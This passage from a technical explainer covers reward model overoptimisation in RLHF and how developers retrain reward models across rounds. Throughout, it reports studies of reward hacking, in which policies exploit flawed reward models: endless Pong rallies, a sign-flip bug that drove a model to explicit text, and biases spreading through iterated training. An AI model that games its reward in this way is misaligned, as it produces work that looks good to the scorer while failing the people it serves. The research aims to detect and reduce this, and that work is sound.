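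Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence for it. The reinforcement learning formula was not tested this way, and it can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements serve as the gold score. But a quadratic in d fitted those results about as well. I would therefore trust the rise and fall of the gold score more than the exact curve.

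The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a reward model with 12 million parameters selected answers to a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 responses, it selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it selected a response about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it selected one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

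With a larger reward model, the policy could move further from its starting point and gain more before the gold score started to fall, because β fell smoothly as the reward model grew while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. The size of the policy made little difference to overoptimisation. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger policy gained less from optimisation.

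Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to distribution shift, because independent, normally distributed errors would slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it. But heavy-tailed errors could also reverse it, and the experiment doesn't rule them out.

### Would more early labels be enough?

Gao and colleagues found that training a 12-million-parameter reward model on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training four times over the same 2,000 had no effect. They found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

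Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They consider a simplified world in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Labels on one response then reveal nothing about a response that no one has compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so a policy can do no better than to pick the best of those. If K is the largest KL divergence the policy may reach, and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to the current prompt, the expected gain is at most

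$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Even in the most favourable case, p = 1, this ceiling rises slowly with the number of comparisons. With no limit on K, it is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Doubling it from 3.8σ would take about a trillion comparisons.

This limit also seems to apply to real reward models, even though they generalise between responses. Aouad and colleagues tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew all the comparisons from the starting policy, so the experiment tests early labels in particular. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose roughly in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

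Aouad and colleagues also conclude that the KL divergence a policy can safely use grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, 500 times as many labels would not quite double the safe divergence. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but left for future work both policy training and the collection of labels as the policy changes. Their result is evidence that adding more early labels brings slow improvement, but it doesn't establish how much better fresh labels would be.

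### How fast does accuracy fall?

The gold score measures the damage to the policy, but Ackermann and colleagues tested the reward model itself. They used a toy task where each action is a point on a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface. They drew pairs of samples from the current policy and checked how often the reward model ranked each pair in the same order as the true reward. The reward model was accurate on the first policy's samples, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward improved for a while and then got worse.

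This example shows the mechanism most clearly, but the task almost guarantees the result. The reward model had a single hidden layer of four units, far too few to represent the whole surface. A large language model might lose accuracy more slowly.

Lambert describes a 2022 experiment with human labels by Bai and co-authors that suggests the same thing. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on one reward model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains on the first model no longer came with gains on the second. The first model's scores may have diverged from human preferences earlier, since both models learned from the same kind of data and would tend to share the same errors.

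A policy can change without its rewards immediately becoming inflated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on the scores of a judge calibrated to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The paper checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key that the judge never had. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's real accuracy, and the gap didn't grow. Lambert calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, which I think is too strong as a description of every training run. But the paper's runs were short and used questions with definite answers, so they are weak evidence about longer training on matters of taste.

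### Was the missing KL penalty to blame?

One objection to the 2017 result is that Christiano and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which developers of language models usually use. Perhaps the Pong agent failed because nothing limited how far its policy could move, and a frozen reward model is fine with a penalty.

The algorithm used for the robots limits how far the policy can move in a single update, but many small updates can still take it anywhere. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy wouldn't have worked in Pong, however, because it couldn't have taught the agent the value of scoring a point. A strong penalty would have kept the agent close to the random play it started from, and a weak one would have let it reach the endless rallies.

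The experiment by Ibarz and colleagues comes a little closer to a test. Their training method included a term that favoured the expert's actions in the situations the expert had recorded. The agents with frozen reward models were probably trained with this term too, yet they still failed in three games. But the term had no direct effect in situations outside the recordings, so it restrained the agents much less than a KL penalty would.

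For language models the objection is stronger, because the starting policy already writes sensible text and doesn't have to move far. Gao and colleagues did most of their runs without the penalty, but they also tested it at several strengths. At every strength they tested, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, much as if they had stopped training early, which can prevent a collapse. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues measured no such benefit, though they warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

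A penalty can also hold the policy back too much. In a summarisation test by Ackermann and colleagues, a policy trained with a frozen reward model and the usual penalty beat the reference summaries 59.6% of the time, according to the gold model. Measuring the penalty from a more recent policy instead of the original one, with the same reward model, raised this to 67.5%. Correcting the reward model as well raised it to as much as 71.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from loosening the penalty, although each figure comes from a single run. In a separate comparison, adjusting the strength of the ordinary penalty also helped, but never matched the corrected reward model.

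How far a policy has moved is a crude guide to danger. *CriticHack* (2026) compared robot policies trained on different rewards computed from images, and the distance each policy had moved did not explain the differences in how well they performed.

I think the objection refutes the broad claim that a frozen reward model always ruins the policy, but it doesn't establish that a frozen model is as good as an updated one. The developer still has to choose how strong the penalty should be, and the best choice depends on where the true reward peaks, which can't be determined from the frozen model's scores. To find the peak, people have to judge what the policy produces now, and the developer can also use those judgements to retrain the reward model.

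## How is a reward model retrained as the agent moves on?

Retraining alternates between labelling the policy's latest behaviour and training the policy on the updated scores. For a language model, the loop runs as follows:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the starting policy, π₀, and ask people which response in each pair is better. Call these comparisons D₁.
2. Train a reward model, r₁, on D₁.
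3. Train the policy against r₁ for a set number of steps, which gives π₁.
4. Sample new pairs from π₁ and ask people to compare them. Call these comparisons D₂.
5. Choose the labels for the next reward model: D₂ alone, D₁ and D₂ together, or D₂ with a sample of D₁.
6. Train r₂ on those labels, starting either from r₁ or from the checkpoint (a saved copy of a network) that r₁ itself started from.
7. Train a policy against r₂, starting from π₀, from π₁ or from a mixture of the two. This gives π₂.
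8. Return to step 4 with π₂ in place of π₁.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe nearly this loop in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They sample only from the newest policy, because going back to older ones would take more resources and mostly repeat comparisons they already have. For a game-playing agent, short clips of play replace the responses.

### How many labels at the start, and how many later?

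A policy can't learn anything useful from an untrained reward model, and it may learn bad behaviour that later training doesn't undo. In their Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues therefore trained the reward model for 200 epochs (passes through the labels) before the agent started learning. This is a reason to collect plenty of labels at the start, but those labels cover only the agent's early play, and a developer who collects every label then will have none for what the agent does later.

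Of the 5,500 Atari comparisons, 500 came from the untrained agent. On the simulated robots, the untrained agent supplied 25%, or 175 of 700. The rest arrived at a falling rate, which after T steps of Atari training was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5\times10^6}{T+5\times10^6}$$

The labelling rate had halved after 5 million steps and had fallen to one eleventh of its initial value by the end of training, at 50 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula, with 500 initial labels and 6,300 later ones. If followed exactly, the formula gives about 52 new labels for the first 100,000 steps and about 5 for the last 100,000.

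Ziegler and colleagues used a different curve for language models. If N₀ is the number of initial labels, N the total and x the fraction of policy training completed, the number of labels they required was

$$l(x) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\big(1 - (1 - x)^2\big)$$

Here the labelling rate decreased linearly, reaching zero at the end. If the labellers fell behind, policy training paused until they caught up.

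| Policy training completed | Later labels collected, Atari formula | Later labels collected, Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 19% |
| 25% | 52% | 44% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 89% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both schedules collect three quarters of the later labels in the first half of training. This makes sense if the policy changes fastest early, but it is riskier for an agent that reaches new behaviour late. If an agent first reaches a new level of a game after 40 million steps, the labelling rate under the Atari formula has already fallen to a ninth of its initial value. Human labellers also follow such formulas only loosely. On one of the robots, Christiano and colleagues saw irregular progress because a contractor had departed from the usual schedule.

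Developers can also make the early labels more informative. Ibarz and colleagues trained the agent to imitate an expert from recordings before they took the first clips, so the first comparisons showed something closer to real play. In some runs they also paired each of the 1,000 clips in the initial comparisons with a clip of the expert and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. This added 1,000 labels without anyone having to judge the pairs.

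Lee and colleagues had no recordings, so their agent first spent 10,000 steps exploring, with a reward for reaching situations unlike those it had already visited. The reward was the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest situation in its memory. This exploration gave the teacher more varied clips to compare than random movement, which covers few situations and is hard for a person to judge.

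### How often should the reward model change?

Frequent retraining gives the policy less time to exploit any one flaw in the reward model, and each batch of labels comes from behaviour close to the current policy's. But the policy then has to learn from a reward that keeps changing, and each update may be based on very few new labels. Near the end of the schedule used by Ibarz and colleagues, an update added about 5 labels to a set of nearly 6,800.

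Human labellers also take time, which limits how up to date the reward model can be. When Ibarz and colleagues used human labellers, new labels arrived only about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps in between.

Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times, at equal intervals in the number of labels. Because labelling slowed down, the retrainings grew further apart in training episodes. If they divided the later labels into 20 equal batches, the first retraining came after about 51,000 of the 2 million episodes and the last after about 1.55 million. The policy then trained on a fixed reward model for the last 450,000 or so episodes, the longest stretch without an update. By then it had had the most time to move away from its starting point.

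### Keeping old labels and old weights

The summary-scoring example shows what can go wrong if a developer discards old labels. The early labels left the reward model with weights of 0.5 on facts and 0.5 on sentences, while the true weights were 2 and −1. Suppose the policy now writes only padding, and the judge gives six sentences without a fact a score of −6.

If the developer restarts from zero weights and trains on the new label alone, the result is (0, −1), which correctly penalises length but gives no reward for facts. If the developer continues from (0.5, 0.5) with the new label alone, the result is (0.5, −1). The weight on facts stays at 0.5 because a summary without facts provides no information about it. A fact in its own sentence then scores −0.5, although its true reward is +1. In both cases the policy would learn to write nothing rather than state one fact per sentence. Training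 on the old and new labels together gives (2, −1) from either starting point.

Christiano and colleagues kept only the most recent 3,000 labels, so that new labels, which might reflect changed behaviour, would carry enough weight. By the end of a 5,500-label run, the reward model was no longer training on any comparison from the untrained agent. Discarding old labels is reasonable for a small network that can't fit early and late behaviour equally well. But the reward model may stop giving the early behaviour low reward, and the policy may then go back to it.

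Ibarz et al. and Ziegler et al. kept the labels from every round. This takes more computation than training on only the newest labels, and the difference grows with each round. With 1,000 new comparisons per round and one epoch of training per round, four rounds process 10,000 comparisons in total if all the labels so far are used, and 4,000 if only the newest are. Wolf et al. also consider a compromise, in which the training set stays the same size but contains a sample from every round.

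For language models, restarting the reward model from a base checkpoint each time helps limit repeated training on old labels. Ziegler and colleagues did this, with a new final layer, and made a single pass through all the labels so far to avoid overfitting. If they had kept training the same network on the full set, it would have trained on the initial labels 20 times by the last retraining.

The Atari systems, by contrast, kept training the same network and reused labels heavily. After every 100,000 steps, Ibarz and colleagues trained the reward model on 6,250 batches of 16 comparisons. Over a run, that came to 50 million comparisons drawn from only 6,800 labels. They limited overfitting in other ways, such as adding noise to the input images and penalizing large weights. Restarting the network in each of the 500 rounds would have meant relearning how to process the game's images each time.

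Wolf and colleagues describe keeping the old reward models as another way to retain what earlier rounds established. The developer can average their scores or use the lowest. With the lowest score, the policy can exploit an overestimate only if every model shares it, but one model that underrates good behaviour is enough to discourage that behaviour. Both options require running every reward model on every response. Averaging the networks' weights instead produces a single model, so only that model has to be run.

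### Should the policy start again too?

Continuing with the latest policy avoids repeating the computation already done to train it. But the policy may have learned to exploit the old reward model, and Wolf and colleagues warn that it may not unlearn this. Its range of responses may also have become very narrow, leaving little variety for further training and giving the judges nearly identical responses to compare. Restarting from the original policy removes both problems but discards the previous round's training. Wolf and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2022 work, known for its weekly updates, restarted the policy each time.

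A third option is to start partway between the two. If θ stands for a policy's weights, the starting weights for round k are

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{trained}}$$

Setting η to 1 continues from the latest policy, and setting it to 0 restarts from the original.

The reference policy in the KL penalty matters as much as the starting weights. If the reference stays at the original policy, ρ, the ideal policy in the second round is proportional to ρe^(r₂/β), and the first reward model has no effect on it. If the developer instead makes the first round's ideal policy, π₁, the new reference, then

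$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_2(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{\,(r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y))/\beta}$$

When the reference moves between rounds, the scores from the two rounds add up. Suppose r₁ overrates a response by 1 point and r₂ scores it correctly. With β = 0.5, the response remains about 7 times as likely, relative to others, as it would be without the old error. Only a reward model that underrated the response by a point would cancel the error. Moving the reference does let the policy go further from where it started. K rounds with identical scores give the same result as one round with a penalty of strength β/K.

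This calculation assumes that each round reaches the ideal policy. Real training stops before that point, so a policy that continues from the previous round's weights can keep old errors even with a fixed reference.

### Updating continuously

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel: one for acting and policy training, one for comparing clips and one for fitting the reward model. On their hardware, the fitting process typically handled one label for every ten steps the agent took.

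The changing reward influenced the choice of learning algorithm. The researchers used policy gradient methods, which others had already applied successfully to changing rewards. The algorithm used for the robots limits the size of each policy update and relies on this limit to keep the agent exploring. When the reward changes, that may not be enough, because the agent may have stopped trying alternatives by the time they start to score well. The researchers therefore adjusted the algorithm's bonus for random behaviour.

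Ibarz and colleagues divided training into 500 iterations of 100,000 steps and held the reward model fixed within each iteration.

Ziegler and colleagues tried continuous updating with a language model but decided against it for future work. Labelling, reward training and policy training all ran together, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run, and each part was hard to debug separately. Label quality was also harder to control, because a careless labeller's answers might already have gone into the reward model by the time the researchers identified that person. They planned to use separate batches instead, which leave time to check the labels before training.

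They also describe a bug that better labels could not have fixed. It flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training kept the policy's text natural but pushed it towards the lowest score. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. They suggest giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord that lets workers halt a Toyota assembly line.

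### Why some agents must relabel their experience

Policy gradient methods mostly learn from fresh experience and then discard it, so outdated rewards disappear quickly. This is wasteful, because the agent has to keep generating new experience. Off-policy algorithms need less new experience because they also learn from older experience in a replay buffer, but they have to deal with the outdated rewards stored there.

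The algorithm in *PEBBLE*, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains a second network, Q, to estimate the total future reward of taking action a in situation s. For each stored step, it reduces the squared error

$$\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma V(s')\big)^2$$

where r is the stored reward, s′ the next situation and V the estimated value of being there. An outdated r therefore pulls Q towards an outdated answer. Suppose the old reward model gave a manoeuvre +1 and the new one gives it −1, and the buffer holds 1,000 examples with the old score and 100 with the new one. If we ignore later rewards, the best fit is their average, about +0.82. The agent would still treat the manoeuvre as good, even though the current reward model scores it as bad.

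*PEBBLE* avoids this by relabelling the whole buffer after each update of the reward model. Lee and colleagues found that relabelling made learning more stable and considerably improved performance.

Ibarz and colleagues, whose agent also learned off-policy, stored no rewards. Their program computed rewards with the current reward model whenever it drew a batch from the buffer. It drew a batch of 32 stored steps for every four steps the agent took, or about 800,000 stored steps between reward-model updates. Relabelling the full buffer after each update would have meant scoring about a million steps, so the two approaches would have needed roughly the same computation in their case. Computing rewards on demand would need less computation than relabelling if a program drew from its buffer less often.

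Language-model training with PPO doesn't usually need this step, since it scores new responses as the policy produces them.

### Updating in separate rounds

Meta retrained the reward model for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models, in rounds. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, its researchers collected comparisons of the latest chat model's responses to keep the reward model accurate as those responses changed.

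An annotator wrote a prompt and compared responses from two versions of the model. The researchers included the previous version along with the new one, which made the pairs more varied and let them check that the new version hadn't become worse. They held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. One PPO run on the largest model took 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or roughly 18 to 37 hours, so labelling was probably the slower part of the cycle.

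Meta kept its old labels, along with the public comparisons of other models' responses that it had used while collecting its own. The researchers saw no harm from keeping these comparisons and thought they might help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit. They started each reward model from a chat-model checkpoint so that it would have the same knowledge as the model it scored. A reward model without that knowledge might give high scores to false statements.

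Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model, each starting from the base model. For most versions, the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt from the latest model, selected the one with the highest reward-model score and fine-tuned on it. Earlier training therefore carried over through the selected answers rather than the weights. At first they used answers only from the preceding version, but the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, so they added the best answers from all earlier versions. Dropping old data can cause forgetting in the policy as well as in the reward model.

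*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an approach that carries more over from round to round when training a model to solve mathematical problems. In each round, the researchers build a new training set for the reward model from the current policy's answers. They continue training the old reward model on this set, mixing in 10% of historical data. They then make the current policy the new reference and continue training the policy against the updated reward model. Because the reference changes each round, the policy can retain the effects of errors in earlier reward models.

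The training algorithm samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. Only an answer's score relative to its group matters, so switching to a reward model that scores every answer 5 points higher would have no effect on the policy.

The labels for *DeepSeekMath* come from checking whether answers are correct, so a new round requires computation but no human judging. User feedback can also supply labels. In *LLM-Auction*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed a system for Alibaba that places advertisements within a chatbot's answers. To counter distribution shift, the system alternates between updating a reward model on users' responses, such as clicks, and training the language model on the new scores. They tested the design only in simulation, with language models standing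 in for users.

### Doing without a learned reward

If a program can check the answers, a developer may not need a reward model at all. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a language model to reason about mathematics, code and logic with rewards based on fixed rules. One rule compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and another runs code on prepared tests. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these tasks because its researchers had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes extra computation and complicates the training process.

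The reward model DeepSeek used for helpfulness had the same architecture as the policy, so retraining it would mean training a second model of that size. Lambert identifies two main challenges with human preference data: it is expensive and complex to collect, and it must be collected on responses from the model in training. Rule-based rewards avoid both. A rule also doesn't become outdated as the policy changes, although the policy may still produce wrong programs that pass an incomplete set of tests.

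DeepSeek could not write such rules for general helpfulness and harmlessness, so it used learned reward models there. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 comparisons judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, and the safety model from 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The final stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Limiting the steps takes much less work than retraining the reward model, but it also limits how much the policy can learn from that model.

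## Does repeated retraining close the gap?

In controlled experiments, repeated retraining narrows the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward but does not close it. Deployed systems such as *Llama 2* are poor evidence because their developers changed the data and the training methods along with the reward model. Wolf and colleagues isolated the effect in a simulation, where they could repeat the whole retraining loop with one choice changed at a time.

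### Four rounds with a simulated judge

The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, already trained on written examples to follow instructions. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judges, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) had already used a similar set-up for a single round.

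In each round, Wolf and colleagues added 1,000 comparisons of the latest policy's responses, one per instruction. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO against a new reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters. They ran four rounds and repeated most versions with eight random seeds. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 held-out instructions.

The KL penalty was too weak to restrain the policy. At a strength of 0.0001, it deducted only 0.02 points from a policy 200 nats from its starting point. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10⁸⁷ responses to move that far. The results therefore describe retraining under much heavier optimisation than most developers would allow.

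### Comparing distributions as well as averages

Most studies of overoptimisation compare the average reward-model score with the average gold score. These averages can agree even if the reward model scores most responses too low and a few too high. Training then leads the agent to produce more of the overrated responses.

Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the distributions too. They first rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a different zero point or unit would not count as a disagreement. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If r is a score from the reward model, s a score from the gold model, and r′ and s′ are second, independent draws, then

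$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,s)], \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2\ell^2}$$

The function k is near 1 when two scores are similar and near 0 when they are very different, and ℓ sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. The MMD is zero when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose half the gold scores are −1 and half are +1, while the reward model gives a score of 3 to a tenth of the responses and −1/3 to the rest. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but with ℓ = 1 the squared MMD is about 0.28.

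The MMD does not depend on which response received which score. In the same example, a reward model that gave +1 to every response worth −1, and −1 to every response worth +1, would rank the responses backwards and still have an MMD of zero. A low MMD is a good sign only if the average gold score is also high.

### What four rounds achieved

With the first round's reward model, the policy's gold score collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, every version that restarted the policy from its original weights kept a positive score at such distances. The important difference is that the later policies avoided the collapse, since zero has no special meaning on the gold model's scale.

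The best version kept the labels from every round and restarted the policy each time. The gap between its two average scores narrowed with each round, and the policy reached a higher gold score at a given KL divergence. Since each policy started from the same weights and trained for the same number of steps, the improvement must have come from the reward models. The gains were small after about three rounds.

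Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every version. In each round of the best version, the MMD fell as the policy came to resemble the labelled responses, then rose as the policy moved beyond them. This happened fastest in the first round. Retraining made the reward model accurate over a wider range of behaviour, but the policy could still leave that range. With restarts, though, the study shows no sign of alignment collapse, in which retraining strengthens the reward model's errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) examines that problem.

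Some errors take more than three rounds to correct. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports five rounds of retraining in which the preference labels initially favoured an unwanted bias. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts. The bias spread quickly during the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then nearly all the responses had the bias, so GPT-4.1 was mostly comparing biased responses with each other, and its rankings no longer favoured the bias. Response quality fell as the bias declined.

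Would the process settle if it continued? Wolf and colleagues describe a possible end point, a "performatively stable" reward model. If a developer trains a policy against such a model and then retrains the model on that policy's behaviour, the result is the same model again. In symbols, its parameters φ* satisfy

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

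where ℓ is now the training loss and D(φ*) is the distribution of prompts and responses that results from training a policy against φ*. Repeated retraining converges to such a point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the policy's behaviour is not too sensitive to changes in the reward model. Wolf and colleagues doubt that the last condition holds, because PPO can turn a small change in the reward into a large change in the policy.

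The earlier example of a straight-line reward model shows why sensitivity matters. The true reward for a summary of x sentences was 6x − x². If a developer retrains only on the newest summaries, and their lengths are spread evenly around an average of m sentences, the best-fitting line has a slope of 6 − 2m. If each round of policy training changes the average length by a quarter of the slope, an average that starts at 1 becomes 2, then 2.5, then 2.75, and approaches the ideal length of 3. If each round instead changes it by 1.5 times the slope, the average jumps from 1 to 7, and the next reward model pushes it back much too far.

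Even a stable reward model can still underrate something that its policy never does.

### Fresher labels or more labels?

In the best version, the labels became more recent and more numerous with each round. Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data, which partly separates the effect of newer labels from the effect of more labels. All three versions below restarted the policy each round.

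| Labels used in round four | From the newest policy | From earlier policies | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 1,000 | 0 | Much better than round one |
| Equal sample from every round | 250 | 750 | Slightly better than newest only |
| All | 1,000 | 3,000 | Best, especially from 50 to 200 nats |

The first-round reward model also had 1,000 labels, so the gain from using only the newest labels can't be due to quantity. This suggests that newer labels help because they are more recent, although this version had only four seeds. Its reward model had no labels on responses from the original policy, but it still successfully trained a policy that started from the original one. This version's MMD also stayed low throughout the fourth round.

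The further gain from keeping all the labels could come from having four times as much data, from including labels on earlier behaviour, or from both. The equal sample suggests that keeping older labels helps a little even when the total number stays the same. But that sample replaced 750 of the newest labels with older ones, so the small gain may understate the value of keeping older labels. The results hardly changed when Wolf and colleagues made sure that each instruction appeared exactly once in the sample.

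Earlier work conflicts on how much the extra comparisons should matter. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, so the increase from 1,000 to 4,000 here could matter a lot. But in the idealised setting of Aouad and colleagues, four times as many early labels would raise the upper bound on the policy's gain by only about 9%.

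A clearer test would add two reward models in the fourth round, each trained on 4,000 labels for the same 1,000 instructions. One would learn only from the original policy's responses, and the other only from the newest policy's. Comparing the original-policy model with the one trained on the existing mixture of 4,000 labels would measure the value of newer responses at equal quantity. Comparing the newest-policy model with the mixture model would show whether replacing new labels with old ones helps or hurts, and comparing it with the model trained on the 1,000 newest labels would measure the effect of quantity alone. All the policies would need to restart from the same weights.

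### Two tests with equal amounts of data

Anthropic had already run part of this test with human judges. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models were less reliable among high-scoring responses, and attributed this to a lack of such responses in the training data. They therefore asked crowdworkers to compare responses from their best policies, and retrained on the old and new comparisons together. They deployed several versions from different points in training at once to keep the responses varied.

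The first comparison favoured the "iterated online" method, but the online model also had about 20% more data and better training settings. A second comparison used two policies with 52 billion parameters, trained with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the base dataset, which mostly involved models not yet trained with RLHF. The other's was trained on about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 involving best-of-n sampling and 15,000 involving the online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

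The number of labels can't explain that result, so it is good evidence that newer labels help. But the two policies trained on different prompts, because each run took its prompts from its own comparisons. Newer prompts may therefore have contributed along with newer responses.

The gap remained after retraining. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the base dataset, 70% of those with best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from online policies. They saw the decline as a sign that the responses had improved and become harder to tell apart. The decline also means the reward model was least accurate on the behaviour closest to the current policy's.

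That model's scores predicted considerably larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of this gap disappeared when Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' conversations with the policies instead of responses to held-out prompts. New labels on responses to old prompts might not correct this part of the gap, because it came from a change in the conversations.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind with simulated judgements. The judge was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than their 9-billion-parameter policy. It made one comparison for each of up to 200,000 prompts. The offline version took every response from the starting policy. The periodic version sampled from its latest policy and retrained after every 25,600 comparisons, using all the comparisons so far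 and restarting both the reward model and the policy.

With the same number of labels, the periodic version did much better than the offline one. Both versions used the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to the gold model, so the offline version could already stop before a collapse. Fresh labels therefore did more than prevent late overoptimisation.

Asghari and colleagues also report using fewer than 20,000 labels to match the result of offline training on 200,000. The version that achieved this tenfold reduction updated after every 64 labels and also chose pairs of responses on which its reward estimates disagreed, so the frequent updates account for only part of the reduction. They extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at a million labels.

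### Why merging reward models is not the same as keeping labels

A developer could try to save training time by training each reward model on one round of labels and then combining the models. With 70-million-parameter models, Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the models' scores or weights improved little on the newest model alone. Together, the combined models had learned from the same 4,000 labels as the model trained on all the data.

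The summary example shows how merging can lose information. The early labels gave weights of 0.5 on facts and 0.5 on sentences, and training from zero on the padded summary alone gave (0, −1). Averaging the two gives (0.25, −0.25). These weights correctly penalise padding, but they give a summary with one fact in one sentence a score of 0, when its true score is 1. Training one model on both sets of labels gives the true weights, (2, −1), because the labels constrain the weights jointly.

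Merging worked better with 160-million-parameter reward models. By the fourth round, averaging the scores or using the lowest score came close to the results of keeping all the labels. Larger reward models also did better overall. Both sizes tested are tiny by current standards, so the comparison can't establish whether merging would be good enough for a modern system.

### Restarting the policy

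Keeping the latest policy was the riskiest choice in the simulation. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting the policy each round with continuing from the latest one, using an equal sample of labels from every round in both cases. The restarted policy improved in each round, while the continued policy overoptimised again in the second round and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

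A better reward model may not help a policy whose responses have already narrowed, because training rarely samples good responses that the policy has almost stopped producing. Starting the policy partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

Restarting limits how far the policy can improve in each round. In the straight-line example, a policy that returns to one-sentence summaries before every round goes to 2 sentences, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at about 1.67. A policy that continues from its latest state approaches 3. Wolf and colleagues suggest that starting partway could eventually match or beat restarting, especially with larger reward models, but they did not run enough rounds to find out.

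Direct preference optimisation uses no separate reward model, but *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that errors can also grow over successive rounds as the reference policy carries them forward.

Continuing to train the same policy can work when updates are frequent. Asghari and colleagues' online version kept the same policy throughout, updated it and the reward model after every 64 labels, and did much better than the offline version. The short time between updates is one likely reason. The simulation by Wolf and colleagues had 6,000 training steps between updates.

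Frequent updates were not sufficient, however. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. They prevented this by adding a small positive number to the training signal for every response. If the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of beating another, their usual signals are +0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second. Adding 0.05, for example, changes these to +0.25 and −0.15, so training reinforces good responses somewhat more than it suppresses bad ones. Saving an earlier policy or lowering the learning rate also helped, but reduced performance.

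*Seedance 1.0* (2025), a report on a video generator, describes retraining in separate rounds as more stable and controllable than changing the reward model during policy training. It also credits repeated rounds with raising the performance RLHF could reach.

### Larger models and human judges

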